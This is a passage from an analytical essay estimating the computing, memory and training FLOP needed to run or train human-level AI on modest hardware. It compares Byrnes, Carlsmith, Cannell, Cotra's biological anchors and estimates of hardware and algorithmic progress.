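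Byrnes guesses that writing the algorithm directly would cut the computing needed by a factor of about 100, though he says he is giving this number without justification. Applying that factor would lower his range to between 10¹¹ and 10¹² FLOP/s. He keeps 10¹⁴ as a very conservative upper limit and treats the saving as a safety margin.

The calculator argument works best when somebody knows what the device is computing, which can be hard to find out. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in it, which nobody can do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information. If the same happens with the brain, engineers may have to copy more of its machinery and so save less computing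 power.

Byrnes avoids this difficulty by assuming that somebody has already found out how to build a system that can do science as well as John von Neumann, and that people have then spent about three years making it more efficient. On that assumption, he gives a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 can run it at human speed, and an 85% probability that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 can run it at a fifth of human speed or more. Neither estimate includes the chance that anyone finds the algorithm.

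His largest doubt is that researchers could miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computing, build a human-level system anyway by using far more hardware, and still not have found the principle a few years later. Chess gives some reason to think that a program could instead need less computing than the brain. Christiano has pointed out that people once thought chess took much of a person's intelligence, yet a program needs a "brain" much smaller than an insect's to beat any human. Byrnes checked this roughly and thinks a superhuman chess program needs fewer than 50 million weights, while a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano expects science to make better use of the human brain than chess does, but says nobody knows how much better. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about how much computing open-ended research needs.

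### How much a person knows

A system must also fit into memory, and the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information or less. He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and guessed that people could compress it to 100 gigabytes without losing much, and that it would still hold 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person. A person would then hold one gigabyte of such knowledge. The areas that store it make up about a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about ten gigabytes. As a check, he calculated that permanently storing 100 bits every second for 25 years would also add up to ten gigabytes, and that rate seemed rather high to him.

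If Byrnes is right, the brain uses about a thousand synapses to store each bit. He thinks this is possible because synapses also do the brain's calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for instance, has to learn to detect edges separately in hundreds of thousands of places, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere.

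A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that the estimate is circular because it assumes that a 2022 language model already stores everything human-level language requires, which the commenter considered the hardest part of the question. Byrnes replied by asking what the extra hundreds of gigabytes would contain. Models that recognise speech, label images or control robots at least decently already exist, and he believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte.

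Byrnes did change his mind when another reader reminded him of people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes worked out that the text alone would take about three gigabytes with good compression, and possibly much more, since Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress. In June 2024 he called his ten-gigabyte limit "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes.

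A system that used 100 gigabytes would not fit on one RTX 4090. It would need five, which a small group could still afford. Memory bandwidth would matter too. The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read ten gigabytes of knowledge 100 times a second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. Five cards holding 20 gigabytes each could read all 100 gigabytes 50 times a second.

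Byrnes nevertheless kept his 75%. The 100 gigabytes are an upper limit, not a best guess, and he had already allowed for some error. He also doubts that a mind has to consult everything it knows for each thought. People often fail to remember something until a friend gives them a hint, which suggests that most memories are inactive at any moment. If an AI could work the same way, a PC could keep most of the AI's knowledge in ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper, and copy only what it needed to the graphics card.

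In a second correction made at the same time, Byrnes noted that a learning system may need much more memory than its finished knowledge takes up, because it has to keep track of many hypotheses about the world, most of which will turn out to be wrong. Human-level AI as defined here must be able to learn, so it could need this extra memory even after training. Byrnes guesses that updating these hypotheses accounts for less than 1% of the brain's activity and that a compact store of established beliefs can serve the rest. He has no measurements to support this, and of his estimates for running the system, it probably matters most to whether a single card is enough.

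### Cannell's thousand cards

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, accepts 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses a second as the better estimate, but he disagrees with Byrnes about what a graphics card can do with them. A card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full tables of numbers. Most pairs of neurons in the brain are not connected, so a table of their connections is mostly zeros, which the card multiplies anyway. In his comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Cannell estimates that 10¹⁴ synapses would become at least 10¹⁵ table entries. If the card went through them 100 times a second, it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

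Memory bandwidth is a separate problem, because a program that runs a single mind can't reuse much of the data the card fetches. Cannell estimates that each operation requires fetching about one byte, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second for the whole brain. The RTX 4090 fetches 10¹² bytes a second, so running the program would take 100 cards, however fast their processors were. In his 2023 essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he estimates that graphics cards do arithmetic 100 to 1,000 times faster than memory operations. Chips that keep memory next to the processing units could narrow this gap.

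Cannell estimates about 1,000 cards once he includes the memory needed to hold a network as large as the brain. The same cards could run about 1,000 agents at human speed, because the agents would share one set of weights, and a weight that a card has fetched for one agent can serve the others too. That is about one card per agent, as Byrnes expects, so the two estimates are nearly the same for a data centre with enough work for 1,000 agents. A small group that wants one agent would still need all 1,000 cards. Even at $1,000 each, they would cost $1 million, ten times the upper limit for modest hardware. Renting would be more realistic. At about $5,000 a year for each card, a price Cannell has used, $100,000 would rent all 1,000 cards for about a week. In that week the agents would together do roughly 20 years of one person's thinking.

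Cannell doesn't think compression solves the problem, because compact storage usually requires more computing. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all its weights to work out the colour of any one point. A large index takes up much more space but finds the same point in a few steps. In his view the brain is like the index, because it has many synapses but few are active at any moment. A program compressed to ten gigabytes would need more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

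Byrnes answered that if the brain's layout saved a lot of computing, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP for one forward and one backward pass through its network, which he compares to having one thought. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the whole cortex, the tenth of it that deals with language and concepts would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. By these figures, GPT-3 is ten times more efficient. Cannell redid the calculation with 10¹³ FLOP/s for the brain and 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for GPT-3, which makes the two about equal given how rough the numbers are.

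Neither version shows that the brain gets far more out of each operation, which counts against Cannell. But both treat one pass through GPT-3 as worth about as much as a human thought. Cannell points out that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much text as GPT-3, and argues that its much larger network makes this possible. Byrnes thinks people learn faster because they have a different learning algorithm. If Cannell is right, a system that learns as well as a person needs a network about as large as the brain's. Byrnes says the exchange left him with some doubts about memory bandwidth, so he lowered his probabilities a little.

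### One byte per synapse

Some estimates of the memory needed are far larger than Byrnes's. In a reply to him, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and one byte per connection, or 68 terabytes in total. At 1,000 updates a second, 17 of NVIDIA's H100s would in theory be fast enough, but holding the weights would take about 960 data-centre cards, costing some $24 million. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,000 terabytes. It cites measurements that Carlsmith reports as at least 4.7 bits per synapse, which comes to between 60 and 600 terabytes for 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.

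People who simulate brains run out of memory before they run out of processing power. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the connections of his simulated brain, more than he had, so his program recomputed them at every step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) concludes that simulations of mammalian brains now depend mainly on memory capacity and on how fast chips can exchange data, and less on processing power. However, these simulations copy the brain's wiring, which a human-level AI may not need to do.

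Byrnes's best reply to the engineer is that existing models handle language, images, speech and movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes. The engineer conceded that a human-level system would probably need less than 68 terabytes, but still doubted that one RTX 4090 would be enough. Such a system could consist of many specialised networks and load only those the current task requires. The best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which is far less than a byte per synapse but ten times Byrnes's upper limit, and they are not human-level.

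### The forecasters' figure

The Metaculus median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Byrnes disputes, is 300 times the amount Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Byrnes found only one forecaster who gave a specific reason for such a high number. That forecaster expected evolution to have brought the brain within a factor of about 100 of Landauer's limit, so that nearly all of the brain's energy would go to computation. Byrnes objects that much of the energy only moves signals from place to place. A neuron uses energy along the whole length of its fibre to carry a spike, but the information in the spike doesn't change on the way. A typical spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the basic unit of heat energy. If most of that energy went to computation, each spike would have to do the equivalent of millions of FLOP, which he finds implausible.

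His objection defeats that argument, but the forecast may still be right. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough with the right software, and Byrnes assumes somebody has found a very good algorithm. The forecasters had to predict the software engineers will have five years after the first demonstration, which could use more computing than necessary. The median of 3 × 10¹⁷ and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ could therefore both be right.

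### What each assumption means in graphics cards

The table converts the estimates into numbers of RTX 4090s, each with 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, 24 gigabytes of memory and 10¹² bytes a second of memory bandwidth. Each row covers only one requirement, but a real system would have to meet all of them at once.

| Assumption | Requirement | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed: Carlsmith's low end | 10¹³ FLOP/s | 1, mostly idle |
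| Speed: Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | about 1 |
| Speed: probably enough, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 12 |
| Speed: Carlsmith's high end, or Cannell's tables full of zeros | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 1,200 |
| Speed: Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3,600 |
| Bandwidth: one byte fetched per operation | 10¹⁴ bytes a second | 100 |
| Memory: Byrnes in 2023 | 10 gigabytes | 1 |
| Memory: Byrnes since 2024 | 100 gigabytes | 5 |
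| Memory: one byte per synapse | 68 terabytes | 2,800 |

At $1,000 a card, $100,000 buys 100 cards but not the computers to run them in. A small group could easily afford enough cards for Byrnes's figures and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵, but not quite enough for Cannell's bandwidth figure, and nowhere near enough for the rows with more than 1,000 cards.

A group that lacks processing speed can accept a slower system. If human-level AI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a single card with enough memory would need 12 hours to do an hour of human thought, which is still useful for many kinds of work. A shortage of memory is much harder to work around. If the system had to read 68 terabytes of weights for every step of its thinking, a card would take more than a minute per step, even if it could somehow read them all at its full memory speed.

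## How much computing it takes to train one

A group that can't train a human-level system depends on someone else to publish or leak the weights. The total FLOP needed for training therefore determines whether small groups can build human-level AI or only copy it.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes doubts that the difference matters much for oversight. Even if only a few closely watched companies could train such a system, he expects its weights to reach the dark web eventually. Fine-tuning a leaked system would take far less computing than training one, and he thinks it would be about as risky. He may be right about the risk, but his forecast that tens of thousands of actors will train their own systems still depends on how many FLOP training takes.

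### One childhood in FLOP

A brain takes about 20 years, or 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, to grow from a newborn's into a competent engineer's. If it does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, Byrnes's upper limit, the total is

6.3 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s ≈ 6 × 10²² FLOP

Running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain, for about 20 years takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 33 times that much, and Grok 4's about 800 times. With a lower estimate of 6 × 10²² FLOP, the ratios are about 330 and 8,000. By either estimate, the large companies have had enough computing for years to train an algorithm that learned as well as a child, if anyone had one.

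A small group might too. At the rental prices given earlier, $100,000 buys about 10²³ FLOP, so a childhood would cost about $60,000 at the lower speed and $600,000 at the higher one. The lower price is within a modest hardware budget, but it covers only one run, and developers rarely get a new method right the first time.

Training on a single gaming card is much harder. An RTX 4090 at its full 32-bit speed would need 24 years to do 6 × 10²² FLOP, longer than the child takes. *Foom & Doom 1*, by Byrnes, suggests "many months". In nine months at that speed, the card would do 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the true requirement would have to be about 30 times lower. If the algorithm suits the card's fastest low-precision arithmetic, the 24 years shrink to three, and the requirement would have to be only four times lower. Byrnes's more realistic setup, ten H100s for a couple of weeks, also depends on a lower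 requirement. At the speed per chip achieved in Grok 4's training, they would do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a ninth of the computation in a childhood.

Byrnes assumes that an AI could grow up at least 100 times faster than a person, for three reasons. Chips can take each step faster than neurons, many copies can gather experience at once and pool what they learn, and people are inefficient learners from a developer's point of view. Only the last reduces the FLOP needed. A hundred copies that each run for ten weeks use about as much computing as one that runs for 20 years. Running copies in parallel on many machines shortens the wait. On a single card, it helps only because the card can use each weight it fetches for several copies, which brings it closer to its advertised speed.

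The rest of the saving has to come from a true need below 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. With the hundredfold saving that Byrnes expects from writing the brain's algorithm directly, 20 years come to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which one card could do in three months. "Many months" is therefore consistent with his other guesses, but he argues in detail for 10¹⁴ and not for the factor of 100. He doesn't list the human inefficiencies, though he puts the brain's computing for irrelevant jobs, such as smell, at perhaps a factor of two. He says he won't defend the single-card claim in *Foom & Doom 1*. The part he does defend supports a training run costing tens of thousands of dollars, not one on a gaming PC within a year.

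A small group might be able to afford even Cannell's 1,000 cards for training, since renting them for a week would give 1,000 agents a combined total of nearly 20 years of experience. But children build each year on what they learned the year before, and nobody knows whether 1,000 agents running for a week in parallel would learn as much as one agent running for 1,000 weeks.

### Cotra's anchors

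All of these figures assume an algorithm as good as the brain's. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological starting points, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

Her lifetime anchor extends the childhood calculation to cover the brain's computation from birth to age 32, according to Epoch AI. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, but her median estimate was about 10²⁸ because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave this anchor a weight of only 5%.

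Her evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Scott Alexander's retrospective on the report, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), gives 10⁴⁵ instead. He adds that the estimate counts only nematodes, tiny worms so numerous that all other animals would add almost nothing to the total. No small group or company will have that much computing in the next two decades.

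Cotra relied most on the neural-network anchors, which combine the brain's speed with the way the networks of 2020 learned:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model needs for one second of human-speed thought. Her central estimate was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because the designs of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain. P is the number of weights, about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses. The number of examples needed is K × P^α, where K and α come from experiments on how that number changes as a network grows. H, the horizon, is how many seconds of thought each example takes before there is feedback on how well the model did.

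A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company may have to wait years for it. Cotra considered horizon lengths (H) from one second to several years plausible, and H was her largest source of uncertainty. She expected that short-horizon models could take over a good deal of work, such as customer service and routine programming. But she thought a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection had shaped with feedback only once a generation. Her median estimates of training compute run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

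Alexander thinks both extremes are wrong. AI systems already do tasks that take people hours but are not yet human-level, so he rules out a horizon of seconds. He thinks a horizon of years is unnecessary because people can split most projects into shorter tasks. A horizon of hours to days falls near the middle of Cotra's range, and using it alone barely changes her forecast. Her largest error was in estimating how fast better methods reduce the computing needed for training.

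The table gives each estimate in years of work for one RTX 4090 at full 32-bit speed.

| Estimate | FLOP | Years on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Childhood at 10¹² FLOP/s, with Byrnes's undefended saving | 6 × 10²⁰ | 0.24 |
| Childhood at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²² | 24 |
| Childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 6 × 10²³ | 240 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 7,600 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 190,000 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | 4 million |
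| Cotra's neural-network anchor, short horizon | 10³¹ | 4 billion |
| Cotra's neural-network anchor, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky's doubts about brain-based forecasts apply to every biological row in the table. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that the more people know about building minds, the less computing they need, but nobody knows how much less. Biology provides only one data point, the amount evolution needed using methods quite unlike an engineer's.

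His example is an estimate from about 2006 that evolution used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain. He says he dismissed it as absurdly high at the time, even though he didn't know that gradient descent, the step-by-step correction of weights that trains today's models, would be the alternative that needed less computing. Repeating evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and people mostly get better at designing one over time, so such an estimate is much more likely to be too high than too low. He expects Cotra's neural-network anchors, which assume gradient descent on a model the size of a brain, to be too high for the same reason. If human-level AI arrives as late as 2040, he thinks researchers will have found a different route by then.

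Cotra did allow for better methods, by assuming that the computing needed would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubts that inventions produce a steady rate of improvement. He calculates that Cotra's rate implies someone using only 2006 methods could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of the 2010s, with eight to 16 times as much computing. In 2006, researchers were only beginning to train networks several layers deep.

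Defenders of the report answer that it was meant to put a bound on the date, not to predict the method. They argue that transformative AI should arrive by the 2050s if the known method becomes affordable by then, and earlier if somebody finds a better one. On that reading, 10³¹ FLOP is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, and a small group can learn almost nothing from a limit that high. By early 2026, Alexander saw no sign of the new method Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky's view that 2050 was too late has held up better, but mainly because the existing approach improved faster than Cotra assumed.

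The objection also applies to the childhood calculation. If the brain's computing doesn't determine what an artificial design needs, neither 6 × 10²² FLOP nor 10³¹ is a forecast. Byrnes can reply that he expects the design to use the brain's learning algorithm. Anyone who expects human-level AI to work differently can't use any estimate based on a childhood, low or high.

### Twenty years or several hundred million

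The low and high estimates differ mainly in how much experience they assume. As noted earlier, training takes about 20 times as much computing as a year of running for a person and, on Karnofsky's figure, several hundred million times as much for AI. Cotra's short-horizon anchor implies about 30 million times as much, since 10³¹ FLOP would run a mind that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 30 million years.

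Current models fall in between. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that frontier models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A model running nonstop at roughly human speed, say three tokens a second, would process about 95 million a year. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computing as producing one, because the computer must also calculate how to correct the weights. Training on ten trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing as running the model at that speed for about 300,000 years, and training on 100 trillion takes as much as running it for about three million. The number of years grows with the size of the model, because larger models need more data to use their weights well.

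Suppose a human-level system ran at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about the speed of one gaming card, but learned as inefficiently as today's models. Training it would take between 10²⁷ and 10²⁸ FLOP, or two to 20 times as much as Grok 4 took. With Karnofsky's ratio, it would take about 10³⁰ FLOP. In either case, a hobbyist could run the system at home but couldn't come close to training it.

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, has suggested that people stop learning too early. A network as large as the brain might use computing most efficiently by learning for millions of years, but our ancestors died long before that. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the difference. He doesn't think the brain's memory is large enough for the argument to work. People's skills also tend to plateau, which is hard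 to explain if the brain has barely begun to use its capacity, though ageing complicates the comparison. And the rule for balancing a model's size against its data comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models, so it may not apply to the cortex.

### Why people need so little data

Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour and 200 million tokens by adulthood. A frontier model trains on at least 50,000 times as many tokens, and perhaps a million times as many.

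Evolution may have done part of the training. In that case a newborn is more like a model that has already seen millions of lifetimes than a blank network, and Cotra's higher figures look less absurd. Byrnes mostly rejects this. He accepts that evolution tuned the brain's layout and learning rules, but thinks a small team could find good enough settings by trial and error. Patel points out that the genome holds about three gigabytes, while frontier models take up terabytes, so evolution can't have passed on a trained network. It could have passed on goals and rewards, which the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers its more important contribution. Those would fit in the genome, but a developer might still need a lot of computing to find them.

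Prior knowledge from a person's own life also makes some comparisons unfair. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues changed a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and keys. People who had finished the original in under two minutes took more than 20. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours likewise brings 16 years of experience with moving objects. Byrnes accepts this, but he argues that nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He thinks that if one existed, somebody would have used it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data. One critic replied that there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving. Such a system would be too big for a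 car's computer, which might be one reason nobody has built it.

Some researchers count what children take in through their senses as training data. One estimate is that the eyes send the brain about 300 terabytes by age 12, roughly 15 times the information in a large training corpus. Patel estimates that a childhood's sensory data amounts to only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far less than such a corpus. The two estimates differ by a factor of thousands, mostly because it isn't clear how to count what a child sees. Patel and Byrnes note that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent as everyone else, so most of this data can't be essential.

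The brain's size explains less than one might expect. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to the errors of language models with N weights and D tokens of training data:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E, A and B are constants. When developers balance size and data to get the most from their computing, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would remove the middle term, so the data term could double without raising the error. That allows D to shrink by a factor of 2^(1/0.28), or about 12. Patel gets a similar figure of ten. Because this is far smaller than the gap, which is a factor of at least 50,000, he concludes that people learn according to a different curve. The formula comes from models far smaller than the brain, but it would have to be badly wrong for size alone to explain the gap.

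That leaves the learning method, and methods that need less data can need more computing. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that Wang and colleagues published in 2024, builds an internal model of a game and uses it to plan. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It needs little real experience because it does far more computation on each piece of it. Other known ways to save data, such as replaying old experience and generating new examples from old ones, also tend to require more computing. Critics of Byrnes conclude that a child's data efficiency is no evidence that training would take little computing. They estimate that training a human-level system would take at least 1,000 times the computing that the best consumer card can provide, though they allow that such a card might run the finished system.

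Byrnes replies that people can't be doing a huge amount of hidden practice, because someone who replays a memory or plays chess in their head is mostly not paying attention to anything else. He adds that his low estimate comes mainly from how much computing he thinks the brain does, not from data. If he is right about the brain, the 6 × 10²² FLOP already includes a child's replaying and planning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes reducing both data and computing by training a very oversized network in large, fast steps on a small, varied and carefully filtered set of examples, which it suggests is how brains learn. If this worked at scale, the critics' trade-off between data and computing would no longer hold, but the oversized network would still have to fit in the memory of a small group's computers.

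## How fast the cost of a fixed ability falls

A training run that only a large company can afford today may fit a small group's budget some years later. Chips do more arithmetic for each dollar, and better methods and data reach the same ability with less arithmetic. Forecasters usually express each trend as a yearly factor and multiply the two:

yearly fall in cost = growth in FLOP per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

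*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year and algorithms by a factor of about 3. Together, these gains would cut the cost of training a model to a given ability almost fourfold each year. Algorithmic progress alone would have reduced a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2024.

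Researchers know the hardware factor fairly well, but they know the algorithmic factor less well. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects the published estimates of the algorithmic factor, and their error bars range from 1.1 to 300.

### Computing per dollar

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 and divides it by what buyers paid. After inflation, a dollar bought about 49% more computing power each year, or twice as much every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval for the annual increase is 36% to 66%.

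The figure rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then about doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Three years with one jump is a short record, but a longer comparison also gives 49% a year. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. An older Epoch AI analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, found that FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, or 39% and 32% a year. A hobbyist who buys gaming cards may do better to plan on 32%, since the 49% comes only from data-centre chips.

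A group has to buy or rent new chips to get these gains, because old ones hold their price. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Some of the best chips also cost outsiders much more than they cost the companies that design them. At the price Google pays its manufacturers, its TPU v6e does almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100, but anyone who rents one also pays Google's margin.

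Memory improves more slowly than speed. Across the 47 machine-learning chips in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, speed doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four. At those rates, speed would grow about 400-fold over two decades and memory 32-fold. Memory on gaming cards has grown even more slowly. NVIDIA's top model had 24 gigabytes in 2020 and 2022, and 32 in 2025. Data centres also compete with PC makers for memory chips, so strong demand for AI can make a gaming PC more expensive even while processors improve.

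If the memory of a gaming card doubled every four years from the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes in 2022, one card would hold 100 gigabytes, Byrnes's revised upper limit for a human-level system, by about 2031. A card would not hold 68 terabytes, one byte for each synapse in the engineer's estimate, until the late 2060s. If a human-level system needs that much memory, growth in FLOP per dollar is a poor guide to when one card could run it.

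### Where the algorithmic estimates come from

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to pick an old result and find out how little computing later methods need to match it. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs. By 2019, newer networks matched AlexNet with 44 times less computing, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year.

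Better methods seem to add little when the target is easy, because old methods soon reach it with extra computing. They seem to add far more when the target is hard. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculates that the choice of target alone could change Hernandez and Brown's estimate by a factor of about ten.

The widely used factor of three comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula to each model's size, amount of training data and date. They attributed any improvement that size and data couldn't explain to better methods. By this measure, the computing needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

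The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this "clearly false". In his essay, he reports researcher Parker Whitfill's objection that the assumption could bias the result in either direction and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

The factor of six comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues combined 38 of them into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

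ability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much a model gains from more computing and b is the quality of its methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Finding k required models that share one training recipe and differ mainly in size. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

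The yearly factor depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and a yearly factor of 4, while Llama 3.1 alone gives a k of 0.12 and a factor of 20. The factor rises because a lower k means that computing contributes less to ability, so under the formula, more of the progress must come from methods. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50.

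The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of 13 scores on a combined index of benchmarks, it fits a line through the first model to reach that score and later models that reached it with less training compute. The slope gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year. A weighted average of these factors is about 60, and the median is 16. The paper's overall guess for the following year is 20, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

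Lines fitted to so few models can be far too steep. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computing to train. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of about 240 million a year, which is implausibly fast. OpenAI probably had more efficient methods than xAI all along, so the line shows a difference between the two companies as if it were a month of progress.

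MIRI measures how quickly other developers can match an ability someone has already demonstrated. That is the relevant question for a small group, but it includes shortcuts that don't advance the state of the art. Later developers can train on the outputs of the model they want to match, tune their own model to the tests, or let it write out more reasoning before answering. In one of MIRI's comparisons, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about one-eleventh of the training compute. But it generated about 60 million tokens to answer the same tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model, and cost more to run.

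Ho's own best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but notes that multiple methods all give a factor of several a year.

Multiplying the hardware and algorithmic factors can also count one improvement twice. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suspects this of a guess by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, of about 4 a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its training runs drop from 60% of the chips' peak speed to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Engineers then get back to 60%. They may call that an algorithmic gain of 1.5, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at the usual 60% would count the same gain twice by multiplying by 1.5. Shorter number formats cause a similar problem when a new chip's advertised speed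 already includes them. Epoch AI's current hardware index avoids this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it uses, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers scores no higher.

### What better data contributes

GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out almost six years apart. At Ho's factor of 10 a year, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should need about a million times less computing than GPT-2's to reach the same ability. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could save that much, because the two designs look fairly similar. He thinks much of the saving comes from better data. Developers now filter web pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and use models to generate others.

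A small group can use only some of this data freely. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, according to Ho, and they have little reason to give it away.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, can save even more computing. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of Google's language model BERT and was trained with 3% of the computing. That figure leaves out the computing used to train BERT. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also leave out the larger model, although Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their factor of six. Distillation therefore saves computing only after someone has trained a larger model that has the ability. A small group also needs access to the larger model's outputs, which its owner could restrict.

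Distillation probably explains much of the fall in the cost of running models as well. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected price lists from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark. For a fixed score on hard science or mathematics questions, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can offer them. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year for better methods.

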